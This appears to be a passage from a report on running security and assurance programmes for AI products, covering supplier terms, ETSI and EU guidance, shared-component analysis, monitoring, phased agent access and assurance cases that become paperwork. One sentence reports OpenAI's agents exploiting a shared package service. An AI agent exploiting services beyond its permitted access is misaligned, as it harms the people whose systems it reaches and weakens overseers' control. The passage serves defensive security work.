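A firm that rents its model also depends on the supplier, and can ask it for a fixed model version, notice of changes and a list of known weaknesses. ETSI recommends that developers help with model changes, for example by offering early access and versioned interfaces, so the firm can cite the standard when it negotiates. ETSI also lets organisations that run AI systems consider cost when they choose protections. If the firm builds a high-risk system, the European Union will let it use a simplified form for technical documentation and scale its quality management to its size, although the required level of protection stays the same.

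A large developer should start with the components that its products share. Suppose it has 200 AI products and analysing each one separately takes 80 hours, or 16,000 hours in total. If 60 of those 80 hours are spent on the same login system, mail tool and logging service, the developer could analyse these once in 500 hours and spend 20 hours on each product, reducing the total to 4,500 hours. But a mistake in the shared analysis could affect all 200 products, so a second team and independent testers should check it. The package service that OpenAI's agents exploited was a shared component of this kind.

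Monitoring also deserves a larger share of a large developer's budget, because rare failures turn up far more often in its products and it can afford staff who respond at night. A large developer also has more ways to introduce a product gradually. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend expanding an agent's access in phases and using continuous evaluation to decide when to expand or reduce it.

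### When the programme becomes paperwork

Nearly every step above produces a document, and producing documents is easier than improving security. A team can copy last year's threat model, name an owner who has never read it, and run only the tests it expects to pass. People writing an assurance case may be especially tempted to choose evidence that supports their conclusion, because they know the conclusion before they collect the evidence. The European Union cited a heavier compliance burden than expected as one reason for changing the AI Act.

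AI makes this problem worse because it can produce plausible documents with very little effort. Researchers already use language models to generate assurance cases and to look for weaknesses in them. *LLMs as Judges* proposes a method for reviewing the cases automatically, but treats human involvement in the review as crucial. Without it, a company could use one model to write the case and another to approve it, and nobody there would know why the mail assistant was safe to use.

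The objection is a good reason to judge a programme by what it changes. A company can ask which threat-model entries in the past year led it to remove a permission, fix a check or delay a release. If none did, either the product was unusually safe from the start or the threat model serves no practical purpose.

The company can also test the programme directly by having an engineer secretly switch off one check in the test copy every few months and send a simulated attack. If the tests still pass, they don't cover that check. If the attack gets through and no alert fires, the monitoring has a gap. If an alert fires and nobody calls the owner, the company has found a problem that no document would have revealed.

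Keeping the records close to everyday work also helps. The developers surveyed near Hamburg wanted threat modelling connected to their task-tracking system. The records should be no longer than the risk justifies. For an email sorter that has no private data and can only return the name of a department, half a page may be enough, as long as it includes an instruction to repeat the analysis before connecting the sorter to customer records.
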